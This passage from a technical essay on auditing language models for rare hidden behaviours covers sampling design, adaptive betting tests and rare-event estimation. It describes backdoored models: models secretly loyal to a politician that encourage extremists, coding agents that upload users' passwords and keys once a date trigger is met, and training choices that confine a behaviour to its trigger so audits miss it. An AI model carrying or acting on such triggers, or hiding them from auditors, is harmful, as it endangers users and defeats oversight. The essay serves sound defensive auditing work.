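As with the virus variants, targeting the sample makes detection easier but exaggerates how common the behaviour is. In areas affected by chronic wasting disease, 3.7% of high-risk animals tested positive, compared with 0.15% of low-risk ones. If an auditor finds three harmful outputs in 950 political conversations, the rate in that sample is about 0.3%. Since political conversations are 1% of inputs, they add only about 0.003 percentage points to the rate in overall use.

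### When the guess about risk is wrong

Officials had classed animals killed on the roads as high-risk, perhaps because a sick deer might be slower to avoid a car. But the eight countries tested more than 14,500 of them and found no cases, even in regions where other animals had the disease. Koutsoumanis and colleagues concluded that road-killed animals resemble healthy hunted ones and should no longer count as high-risk. Excluding road-killed animals raised the relative risk of the high-risk groups from 5.6 to 12.4.

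A survey that relied on the old classification could have greatly overstated its sensitivity. If all 76 high-risk animals in the table had died on the roads, and road-killed animals were no more likely to be infected than hunted ones, the survey's sensitivity would have been 45%, not 95%. Road-killed animals were the largest high-risk group in Poland's programme, so its estimate of 96% may be too high.

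A label can also cover animals to which the reason for the risk doesn't apply. In August 2016, lightning killed at least 323 apparently healthy reindeer on the Hardangervidda plateau in Norway. They belonged to the high-risk category of "fallen" animals, but Norway did not treat them as high-risk because lightning strikes healthy and sick animals alike. Similarly, if a trigger depends on what the user wants to do, an auditor who searches for politicians' names could fill the sample with homework questions and news summaries.

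The next table shows how the real sensitivity of the sample of 950 political conversations depends on the share of triggered inputs that are political. The auditor would claim 95% sensitivity in every case.

| Share of triggered inputs that are political | Real sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 50%, as assumed | 95% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1%, the same as their share of all inputs | 6% |
| None | 0% |

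Epidemiologists discovered the mistake about road-killed animals because they had found cases in other groups, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no earlier cases. Meletis and colleagues point out that when an infection is absent, surveillance data cannot show which animals are most at risk of it. Likewise, a long series of clean audits provides no evidence that the auditors sampled the inputs most likely to trigger the behaviour.

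The usual protection is to combine a targeted sample with a random one. Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, designed such a survey for infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease of cattle that Switzerland had eradicated. The survey had to have a 99% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of farms were infected. The researchers asked 15 experts to estimate how much factors such as importing cattle or being near the border raised a farm's risk.

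The planned survey combined a random sample of 1,158 farms with 83 farms that had the most risk factors. Each part would detect the disease with 90% probability on its own, so the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An entirely random survey would have needed 2,259 farms and cost €964,800, compared with €580,600 for the combined one. If the experts were completely wrong about the risks, the combined survey would still detect the disease with at least 90% probability.

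The saving depends on how much the risk of infection differs between farms with and without the risk factors. For a second disease, enzootic bovine leucosis, the experts gave lower relative risks, so the survey needed 600 targeted farms and cost only 8% less than a random one. There is also little evidence that the experts were right. All three farms in a 2009 outbreak of rhinotracheitis had at least one of the risk factors, but so did 60% of Swiss farms, so there was a 22% chance that three farms chosen at random would all have had at least one.

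In the running example, a random sample of about 36,500 inputs and a targeted sample of 730 political conversations would each have a sensitivity of 90%. Together they would reach 99% with about 37,300 inputs, roughly half the 73,100 that random sampling alone would need. The random sample keeps the sensitivity at 90% or more even if the trigger is unrelated to politics. Random sampling also found cases in the deer survey. In 3 of the 16 areas where the programme first detected chronic wasting disease, the first case was an apparently healthy animal.

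### The secret-loyalty audit

Lamerton and Roger tested how much correct information about a trigger helps an auditor. They audited their models that encourage a certain politician's extreme supporters to act, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge, from level 1, where it knew only that models can have hidden objectives, to level 5, where it knew both the politician and the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

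The "static" audits used prompts written in advance and five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer;
- writing the first words of its private notes;
- prompting it without the usual chat format;
- sending one message and letting the model write both sides of the conversation from there.

For each technique and level of knowledge, the researchers wrote ten prompts and sampled three responses to each. An AI grader flagged responses that seemed to reveal the loyalty. The researchers read every flagged response and confirmed 71 of 106 flags across all the models they audited.

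The table gives the number of confirmed detections in 150 responses, combining the five techniques.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The politician, but not the activation condition | 7 | 5 | 9 |
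| 5 | Both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

None of the 1,350 responses at levels 1 to 3 revealed the loyalty. At level 4, the highest success rate for any technique and model was 17% (5 of 30 responses), from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter version. The same prompts produced no detections at any level in the original models, which had no secret loyalty.

Each result of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. The 30 responses also came from only ten prompts. If the three responses to each prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be ten and the upper bound would be 26%. Combining all five techniques gives 0 out of 150 and an upper bound of 2%, or about 6% if each of the 50 prompts is treated as a single observation.

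These bounds apply only to the auditors' prompts. Those prompts probably did not meet the trigger condition, because the same models showed the behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met it.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds conversations with another and adapts to its replies. They ran 20 conversations for each model and level of knowledge. They found no loyal behaviour when they read the transcripts at levels 1 to 3. Petri's scores for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were close to its scores for the original models at levels 1 to 4.

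At level 5, the three trained models showed the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, from smallest to largest. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking responses in 70%, more than the version trained to be loyal. The automated auditor was playing an angry supporter of the politician, and a small model may go along with extreme requests from anybody. Without the original model for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken this compliance for a secret loyalty.

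An auditor who lacks the original model can instead compare responses to prompts that name different politicians. The researchers did this with static prompts for the 7-billion-parameter version at level 5. They detected the loyalty in 18% of 50 responses when the prompts named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when the prompts named one of four others.

Even complete information did not guarantee detection. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which only 3% to 12.5% of the examples were harmful. These models showed the behaviour in 56% to 65% of suitable test conversations. Yet Petri, when given both the politician and the activation condition, produced the behaviour in 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. An auditor can have a description of the trigger and still fail to write inputs that set it off. AuditBench,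 a larger collection of models with planted behaviours, allows wider testing of such methods.

### Why the politician's name helped more

Knowing the politician helped, but knowing the activation condition did not help at all. Lamerton and Roger do not explain why, but their method suggests two reasons.

In the static audits, a response counted as a detection only if it named the right politician, gave the right activation condition and showed the model encouraging extreme action. An auditor at level 3 had to get the model to volunteer the politician's name, whereas the auditor's prompt at level 4 already contained it.

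The other reason is that the trigger needs both parts. The models encouraged extremists who supported a different politician in at most 1 of 100 test conversations. An auditor at level 3 could play an extremist, but had to guess which politician to support. If the auditor chose at random from 50 politicians for each conversation, 20 conversations would have only a 33% chance of including the right one. With a firing rate of 50%, the chance of seeing the behaviour would be about 18%.

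An auditor who knows the politician's name has an easier task, because expressing extreme support for that politician is an obvious thing to try. The name may even lead the model to produce the rest of the trigger itself. In one successful level 4 audit, the researchers told the 32-billion-parameter model that they knew the politician was its "target" and asked what activated its loyalty. The model then wrote the user's next message itself, asking for concrete plans, and answered it with practical guidance.

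In the scenario tree, the value of a clue depends on how much it raises the trigger frequency in the sample. The clue "extreme political views" leaves a large stratum in which nearly every conversation concerns the wrong person, although it sounds more informative than a name. Because each technique used only ten prompts, different wording might still have produced some detections at level 3.

### Leakage as a second route to detection

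An auditor who misses the trigger may still find the behaviour if it leaks onto similar inputs. Let ν be the share of inputs that resemble the trigger without meeting it, and ℓ the probability that the model shows the behaviour on one of them. The chance of a detection from one output becomes

P(detection) = (π · f + ν · ℓ) · Se

Near misses may be much more common than true triggers, so even a low leakage rate can noticeably reduce the sample needed. Suppose that in the running example near misses are 20 times as common, at 0.2% of inputs. If the behaviour leaks onto 2% of them, the sample needed for 95% sensitivity falls from 47,600 inputs to about 30,300. If it leaks onto 22%, about 6,500 are enough.

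Those two rates come from Lamerton and Roger's models. The training data for the main versions included contrast examples, in which the assistant refused users who supported the politician without extreme views, or who held extreme views but favoured somebody else. These models behaved normally in about 98% of conversations without the activation condition. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without contrast examples did so in only 78%.

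That model encouraged extreme action in 5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views and in 39% where the user held extreme views against the politician. It did so in 19% of conversations about other politicians, although the grader's errors suggest the true figure was nearer 13%. The model seemed to have learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whether for or against.

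More training can also reduce leakage. When the researchers trained a model to respond to a fixed phrase, its rate of responding without the phrase peaked at 21% after about 1,000 training examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. A careful attacker can therefore reduce leakage, while a behaviour that arises by accident may have no contrast examples to confine it to its trigger.

Leakage helps only if the audit includes inputs similar enough to the trigger. The model trained without contrast examples leaked far more than the others, yet the static audits at levels 1 to 3 found nothing in it either. Questions about hidden loyalties do not resemble a conversation with an angry voter. A large random sample of real conversations might have done better, because some of them would have been similar to the trigger.

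The behaviour can also appear without its trigger through chance variation in the model's responses. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to upload the user's passwords and keys once the date in their instructions reached 2026. With that date, the agents did so in at least 99.6% of tasks. When the date was earlier and the agents gave their single most likely response, they did so in 0% to 0.6% of tasks, depending on the model. At 0.6%, about 500 tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload without the trigger.

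The researchers then raised the agents' temperature setting, which makes unlikely responses more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the agents attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of tasks with earlier dates, so 75 to 150 tasks would give the same chance of detection. An agent trained only on the harmless examples never attempted the upload in 12,000 trials.

This test needs few resources, but the researchers recognised the upload by searching for its exact text. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have to pick it out from the other odd responses that a high temperature produces. The rate measured at high temperature also does not apply to normal use, unless the auditor reweights the outputs by how likely they are at the normal temperature.

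As in the secret-loyalty experiments, harmless examples limited the leakage. Of the 36 models that had learned the behaviour from data with at least as many harmless examples as harmful ones, 31 showed it in at most 2% of tasks without the trigger. When the harmful examples outnumbered the harmless ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

### Choosing each input in light of earlier results

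Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible politician with every plausible activation condition. With 100 politicians, ten conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 20,000 conversations. An adaptive audit would instead begin with a few conversations per pair and continue only with the pairs that looked suspicious.

Leakage can guide such a search. In the model trained without contrast examples, the behaviour appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of the wrong politicians and in none of 11 about another. It tended to appear most often with the politicians most similar to the right one. An auditor who noticed this pattern could try more politicians of that type and might find the right one.

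If a harmless model would never produce the behaviour, one confirmed case proves that the audited model is not harmless, however the auditor chose the input. The auditor needs statistics when harmless models sometimes do the same thing, as with the small model that went along with extremists, or DeepSeek-R1, which wrote insecure code in 19% of cases where the prompt did not mention Tibet. The auditor then has to show that some kind of input raises the rate.

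Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here because they assume that the auditor fixed the inputs and the sample size in advance. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the auditor tests 20 harmless kinds of input separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeatedly checking the same test as results arrive also makes a false alarm more likely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

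Their solution treats the audit as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the model has no problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each test, the auditor chooses a kind of input and a bet, and the result multiplies the stake. The rules keep the expected multiplier at or below 1 if the hypothesis is true, so no strategy can increase the stake on average. The current value of the stake is called an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an auditor who reports a problem only if the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. This holds whatever inputs the auditor chooses and whenever the auditor stops.

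DeepSeek-R1 provides a convenient illustration. The hypothesis is that no instruction raises the rate of insecure code above 19%, and the auditor bets that the rate is 27%. The multiplier after each program is the probability of the result at 27% divided by its probability at 19%:

Insecure program: 0.27 / 0.19 = 1.42

Secure program: 0.73 / 0.81 = 0.90

If the true rate is 19%, the expected multiplier is 0.19 × (0.27 / 0.19) + 0.81 × (0.73 / 0.81) = 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the auditor finds an instruction that raises the rate to 27%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 160 programs. The auditor may switch instructions at any time, but must include every bet in the total, including those on instructions that showed no effect.

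In this simple version, unsuccessful leads reduce the stake. After 100 programs written under instructions that make no difference, it would typically have fallen to about 0.17, and the auditor would then need about 250 programs with the right instruction instead of 160. Zhou and colleagues limit this loss by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting times, so that part of it has not yet been bet when the auditor finds a good lead. They also let the auditor use earlier results to choose the failure rate to bet on.

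One test of the method used science questions and a simulated AI system that was worse at chemistry. Adaptive audits did much better than ones planned in advance, and the version with both improvements was the best of the adaptive methods at detecting the weakness. An auditor who already knew where to find the weakness needed only 15 to 25 questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Without being given the categories, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on those where agreement was low.

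Both experiments looked for weaknesses that affected at least 5% of inputs, and the trigger in the running example is 500 times rarer. The guarantee against false alarms would still hold, but the search might have nothing to learn from. When a model is weak in a subject, it gives some wrong answers early on, and the auditor can use these to decide where to look next. If a trigger has no leakage, the model's outputs are all normal until the auditor happens to test an input that contains the trigger. For triggers designed to escape testing, there are also proven limits on how much an adaptive search can gain.

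The method can also test whether a model has passed, but the meaning of a pass depends on the auditor. Zhou and colleagues set up a second series of bets, this time against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a fixed budget. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the auditor might always succeed on the next attempt. A pass shows that the model is free of weaknesses above the chosen size only if the strategy would eventually find any that existed. In the experiment with science questions, the audits planned in advance were poor at finding weaknesses, so they often passed systems that had one.

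## Estimating rates too low for the sample to show

When an audit finds no harmful outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate, but auditors cannot tell from a count of zero whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Several newer methods can estimate rates that low from modest samples. They use information beyond the count, such as how likely each prompt was to produce the behaviour, or how the model responds after researchers weaken its safeguards. They work best when many prompts each carry a tiny risk, and most of them fail when the behaviour depends on a rare trigger.

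### Many weak prompts or a few strong ones

In the running example, the model shows the behaviour in 7 of every 100,000 outputs. The behaviour could be diffuse, with every prompt having an elicitation probability of 0.00007, or sharp, with 1 prompt in 10,000 having an elicitation probability of 0.7 and the rest having zero.

The difference between diffuse and sharp behaviours matters when an auditor decides how to allocate a fixed number of runs. With a grader sensitivity of 0.9, running 100,000 different prompts once each gives a 99.8% chance of detecting either kind. Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each gives the same chance of detecting a diffuse behaviour but only a 9.5% chance of detecting a sharp one, because nine times in ten none of the 1,000 prompts contains the trigger.

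If the sample includes a triggered prompt, running it k times reveals the behaviour with probability 1 − (1 − f · Se)^k. The table shows the yield from repeated runs relative to a single run, which is set to 1. The second column uses the running example's firing rate of 0.7, and the third uses a firing rate of 0.01.

| Runs | Same prompt, f · Se = 0.63 | Same prompt, f · Se = 0.009 | New prompt each time |
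|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 4.91 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 9.60 | 10 |

When the trigger usually fires, running a prompt twice gives 1.37 times the yield of running it once. When it fires 1% of the time, ten runs of one prompt yield almost as much as one run each of ten new prompts. These figures assume that every triggered prompt is equally likely to elicit the behaviour. If 70% of triggered prompts always elicit it and the others never do, a second run helps only by giving the grader another chance to detect it, and two runs give just 1.1 times the yield of one.

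New prompts are therefore better than repeat runs unless they are expensive to write. If writing a prompt costs as much as ten runs, about three runs per prompt is best at f · Se = 0.63, and about 44 at 0.009. An auditor who does not know the firing rate can compromise by running each prompt a few times.

Ordinary failures of safety training look closer to the diffuse kind. For example, most of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer only after many attempts.

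Rewording a prompt can reveal more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. An auditor who ran only the original wording 10,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

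### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

A diffuse behaviour leaves evidence in prompts that have not yet produced it. If some prompts in a small sample have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000, a much larger set probably contains prompts with higher ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method with four steps:

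1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

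The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If the trend continues in a straight line, the exponent falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000.

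The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of S falls linearly at high scores. They justify this partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as training grows, so the main support for the assumption is how well the forecasts perform.

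The researchers' main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Instead of sampling responses, the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would give one fixed harmful sentence. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

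Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This is an important advantage for a safety audit, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

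Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response among n prompts, each run once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one, because many small risks add up. With a sample of 1,000 prompts, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful responses, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error in forecasting the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and 100 responses to a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 would usually include none with the keyword.

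### Importance sampling

An auditor can measure small probabilities more cheaply by making the rare event common and then correcting for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to search over inputs. The auditor draws inputs from an altered distribution, q, that favours those likely to cause the behaviour, and gives each input x a weight:

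Estimated rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 if the model shows the behaviour on x, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the probability of drawing x from the original population, and q(x) is the probability of drawing it from the altered one. For example, suppose an auditor oversamples risky inputs by making political conversations half of a sample of 1,000, when they are only 1% of traffic. Each political conversation then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. One harmful output in a political conversation gives an estimated rate of 0.002%, while one in any other conversation gives 0.2%. The estimate is right on average, but a single harmful output in a non-political conversation can multiply it by 100.

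Wu and Hilton gave very small models random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction for the next one. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the events to appear even once in ordinary sampling. Two versions of importance sampling, which used the model's internals to search for inputs likely to produce the chosen token, gave the best estimates.

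Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to responses. They kept the prompt fixed and sampled from an unsafe version of the model. They made this version by measuring the difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding that difference to its activity as it wrote. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

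Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. In 500 responses, about 250 are harmful and each has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated elicitation probability is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 responses would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

This matches the performance Angell and colleagues report. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, which would contain only about one harmful answer at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The check is therefore weak at that rate, and it can't test their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

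More precise estimates of this kind are also more useful for forecasting. Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the split was random, so most original requests probably had rewordings in both groups. That would make the task easier than predicting the response to an unfamiliar request.

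### When the unsafe version misses some harmful responses

Importance sampling works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original model can. In practice, it must also produce them in roughly the same proportions as the original. Suppose the original has two equally likely ways of giving a harmful answer, and the unsafe version almost always uses one of them. Most samples would then give an estimate of half the true rate, and the importance weights would show no sign of the error.

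Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula for the variance of an estimate from N responses:

Variance = (μ² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + χ² / r]

The true rate is μ, and r is the share of the unsafe version's responses that show the behaviour. The quantity χ² measures how far the unsafe version distorts the proportions of different harmful responses, and is zero if that version raises all their probabilities by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and no distortion, 100 responses would give an estimate with a standard error of 10% of μ, however rare the event. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion responses to reach that precision for a one-in-a-billion event.

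Yang and colleagues create the unsafe version by training a copy of the model to make the behaviour more likely, while penalising the copy for drifting away from the original. The training needs a related signal that the researchers can measure, but no examples of the behaviour itself. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important files, they might reward the copy for issuing delete commands.

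In their main test, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in a response. This has little to do with safety, but it let the researchers work out the true rates independently, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. They warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the copy under-samples some route to the behaviour, because the sample may contain no response that took that route.

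*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general framework, in which a sampler repeatedly changes parts of a response to reach unusual responses. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, that sampler found no cases of events known to have probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using the unsafe version. They let the model write many responses in parallel, pausing it at intervals to group the unfinished responses by its internal activity. They then copy responses in small, promising groups and drop some from large, ordinary ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the final estimate is correct on average however they form the groups.

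Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look ordinary and two look promising. The researchers might continue 50 of each kind, giving each promising copy a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of these copies turn out harmful, the estimated rate is 0.2%. If the researchers had instead let the original 100 responses run to the end, the two promising ones would have had only about a 19% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

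The auditor can also reuse the same responses after changing the definition of harmful behaviour. A new definition might include responses that an unsafe version of the model rarely produces.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start with a less safe version of the model, but they use a series of intermediate models instead of weights. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of the two models:

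Mixed logit = α × original model's logit + (1 − α) × less safe model's logit

At α = 0 the mixture behaves like the less safe model, and at α = 1 like the original. The researchers measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is common enough to observe. They find that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. They extend this line to α = 1.

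For instance, if the mixture complies 40% of the time at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in α. The forecast for the original model is then about 0.13%. An auditor could make this forecast from a few hundred responses, without seeing the original model comply.

The test used the open model Qwen 3 4B and a version modified to remove the internal pattern that leads to refusals. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to predict this equally well.

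That figure measures how well the method separates riskier prompts from safer ones, which it could do well even if all its estimated rates were ten times too low. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used the version without refusals directly there, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned their unsafe models to resemble the original more closely. The researchers acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

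### Scoring an estimate of zero

Even these methods sometimes return an estimate of exactly zero, which makes them difficult to compare. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

Loss = (truth / estimate) − ln(truth / estimate) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true rates, which an auditor could not do in practice.

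Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that remains finite. For a true rate r and an estimate e, it is

Loss = ∫ from r to e of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and here α sets the relative penalty for low and high estimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. Larger values of α increase the penalty for low estimates.

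On Wu and Hilton's test, the best method depended on α. The importance-sampling methods, which have to find an actual input that causes the event, often returned zero for the rarest events. A method by Parulekar and Liu, which searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs, performed best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised more, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. An auditor looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

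The same test shows that a zero from such a method is not a clean result, since it may mean that the event is extremely rare or only that the search failed. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other checks, not as guarantees.

### What happens with a sharp trigger

Suppose an auditor measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts perfectly, for a model whose trigger appears in 1 prompt in 10,000. The chance that none of the 1,000 contains the trigger is 90%. If none does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so the straight line describes how risk grows among those prompts.

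In the earlier example, the line gave a forecast of 2% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. If the model also had the trigger, those 100,000 prompts would include about ten with an elicitation probability of 0.7. The original 1,000 would have shown no sign of them. Extreme-value theory still applies, but only to samples large enough to include the part of the distribution that matters. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small for this. They also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

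In the other 10% of samples, at least one prompt contains the trigger. Running such a prompt once would reveal the behaviour 63% of the time, and a few more runs would make detection almost certain, so the auditor would hardly need a forecast.

Methods that estimate a rate for one prompt have a different limitation. Their estimates can be accurate for every prompt in the sample and still give no information about the trigger. If an ordinary prompt's true elicitation probability is one in a billion, importance sampling should report about that figure. The table lists what each method needs and how a sharp trigger affects it.

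| Method | What it needs | Effect of a sharp trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | The riskiest prompts in the sample and in use follow the same line | The assumption fails, because triggered prompts lie far above the line |
| Importance sampling of responses | An unsafe version that covers every kind of harmful response | The assumption can hold, but the estimates cover only untriggered prompts |
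| Weighted ensemble sampling | Internal activity that shows which unfinished responses are promising | The same |
| Path extrapolation | A less safe version, and a straight line between the two models | Removing refusals may not make the triggered behaviour more common |
| Importance sampling of inputs | A search that can find triggered inputs | The assumption fails if the search cannot find the trigger |

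Of these methods, only importance sampling of inputs looks for the trigger itself. Wu and Hilton suggest using it on a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. The auditor would design an input distribution that gives every possible real input at least a small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

The difficulty is finding the trigger. Lamerton and Roger's trigger phrase about the sunset has seven words. If an auditor drew words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of producing that phrase in a given position would be about 1 in 10³³. A search guided by the model's internals can do far better than random guessing, but only if partly correct phrases make the behaviour slightly more likely.

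Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. So an auditor could, in principle, estimate the rate of a behaviour without finding an example.

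The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to develop methods of this kind. One early attempt records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,000 inputs this gives about four billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the behaviour. It did worse than importance sampling in tests with small models, but ARC is more interested in it because it may still work when searching for an example is hopeless. A sharp trigger would be a hard test for this method too, because if the trigger activates a part of the model that stays inactive on all other inputs, no recombination of ordinary activity would reproduce that activation.

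Leakage makes these methods more useful. In the earlier example, near misses made up 0.2% of inputs and the behaviour leaked onto 2% of them. If each near miss has a 2% chance of eliciting the behaviour on each run, a sample of 1,000 prompts contains about two prompts with a measurable risk. Running all 1,000 prompts 100 times would then detect the behaviour about 83% of the time, compared with 9.5% without leakage. But running 100,000 different prompts once each would detect it more than 99.9% of the time with the same number of runs.

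For a sharp trigger, then, an auditor who has many realistic prompts, such as the logs used in deployment simulation, should use most of the budget to test new prompts. The estimation methods are better suited to measuring known weaknesses and checking suspicious prompts that a broader search has found.

### Estimating how much the sample has missed

An auditor can also ask how much of the population consists of kinds of input that the sample does not contain. Statisticians have a simple answer, the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a random sample of n inputs contains f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, then

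Probability that the next input is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Any of the sampled inputs could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other input in the sample was of its kind. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so f₁ / n is a natural estimate of the probability that the next input will be new.

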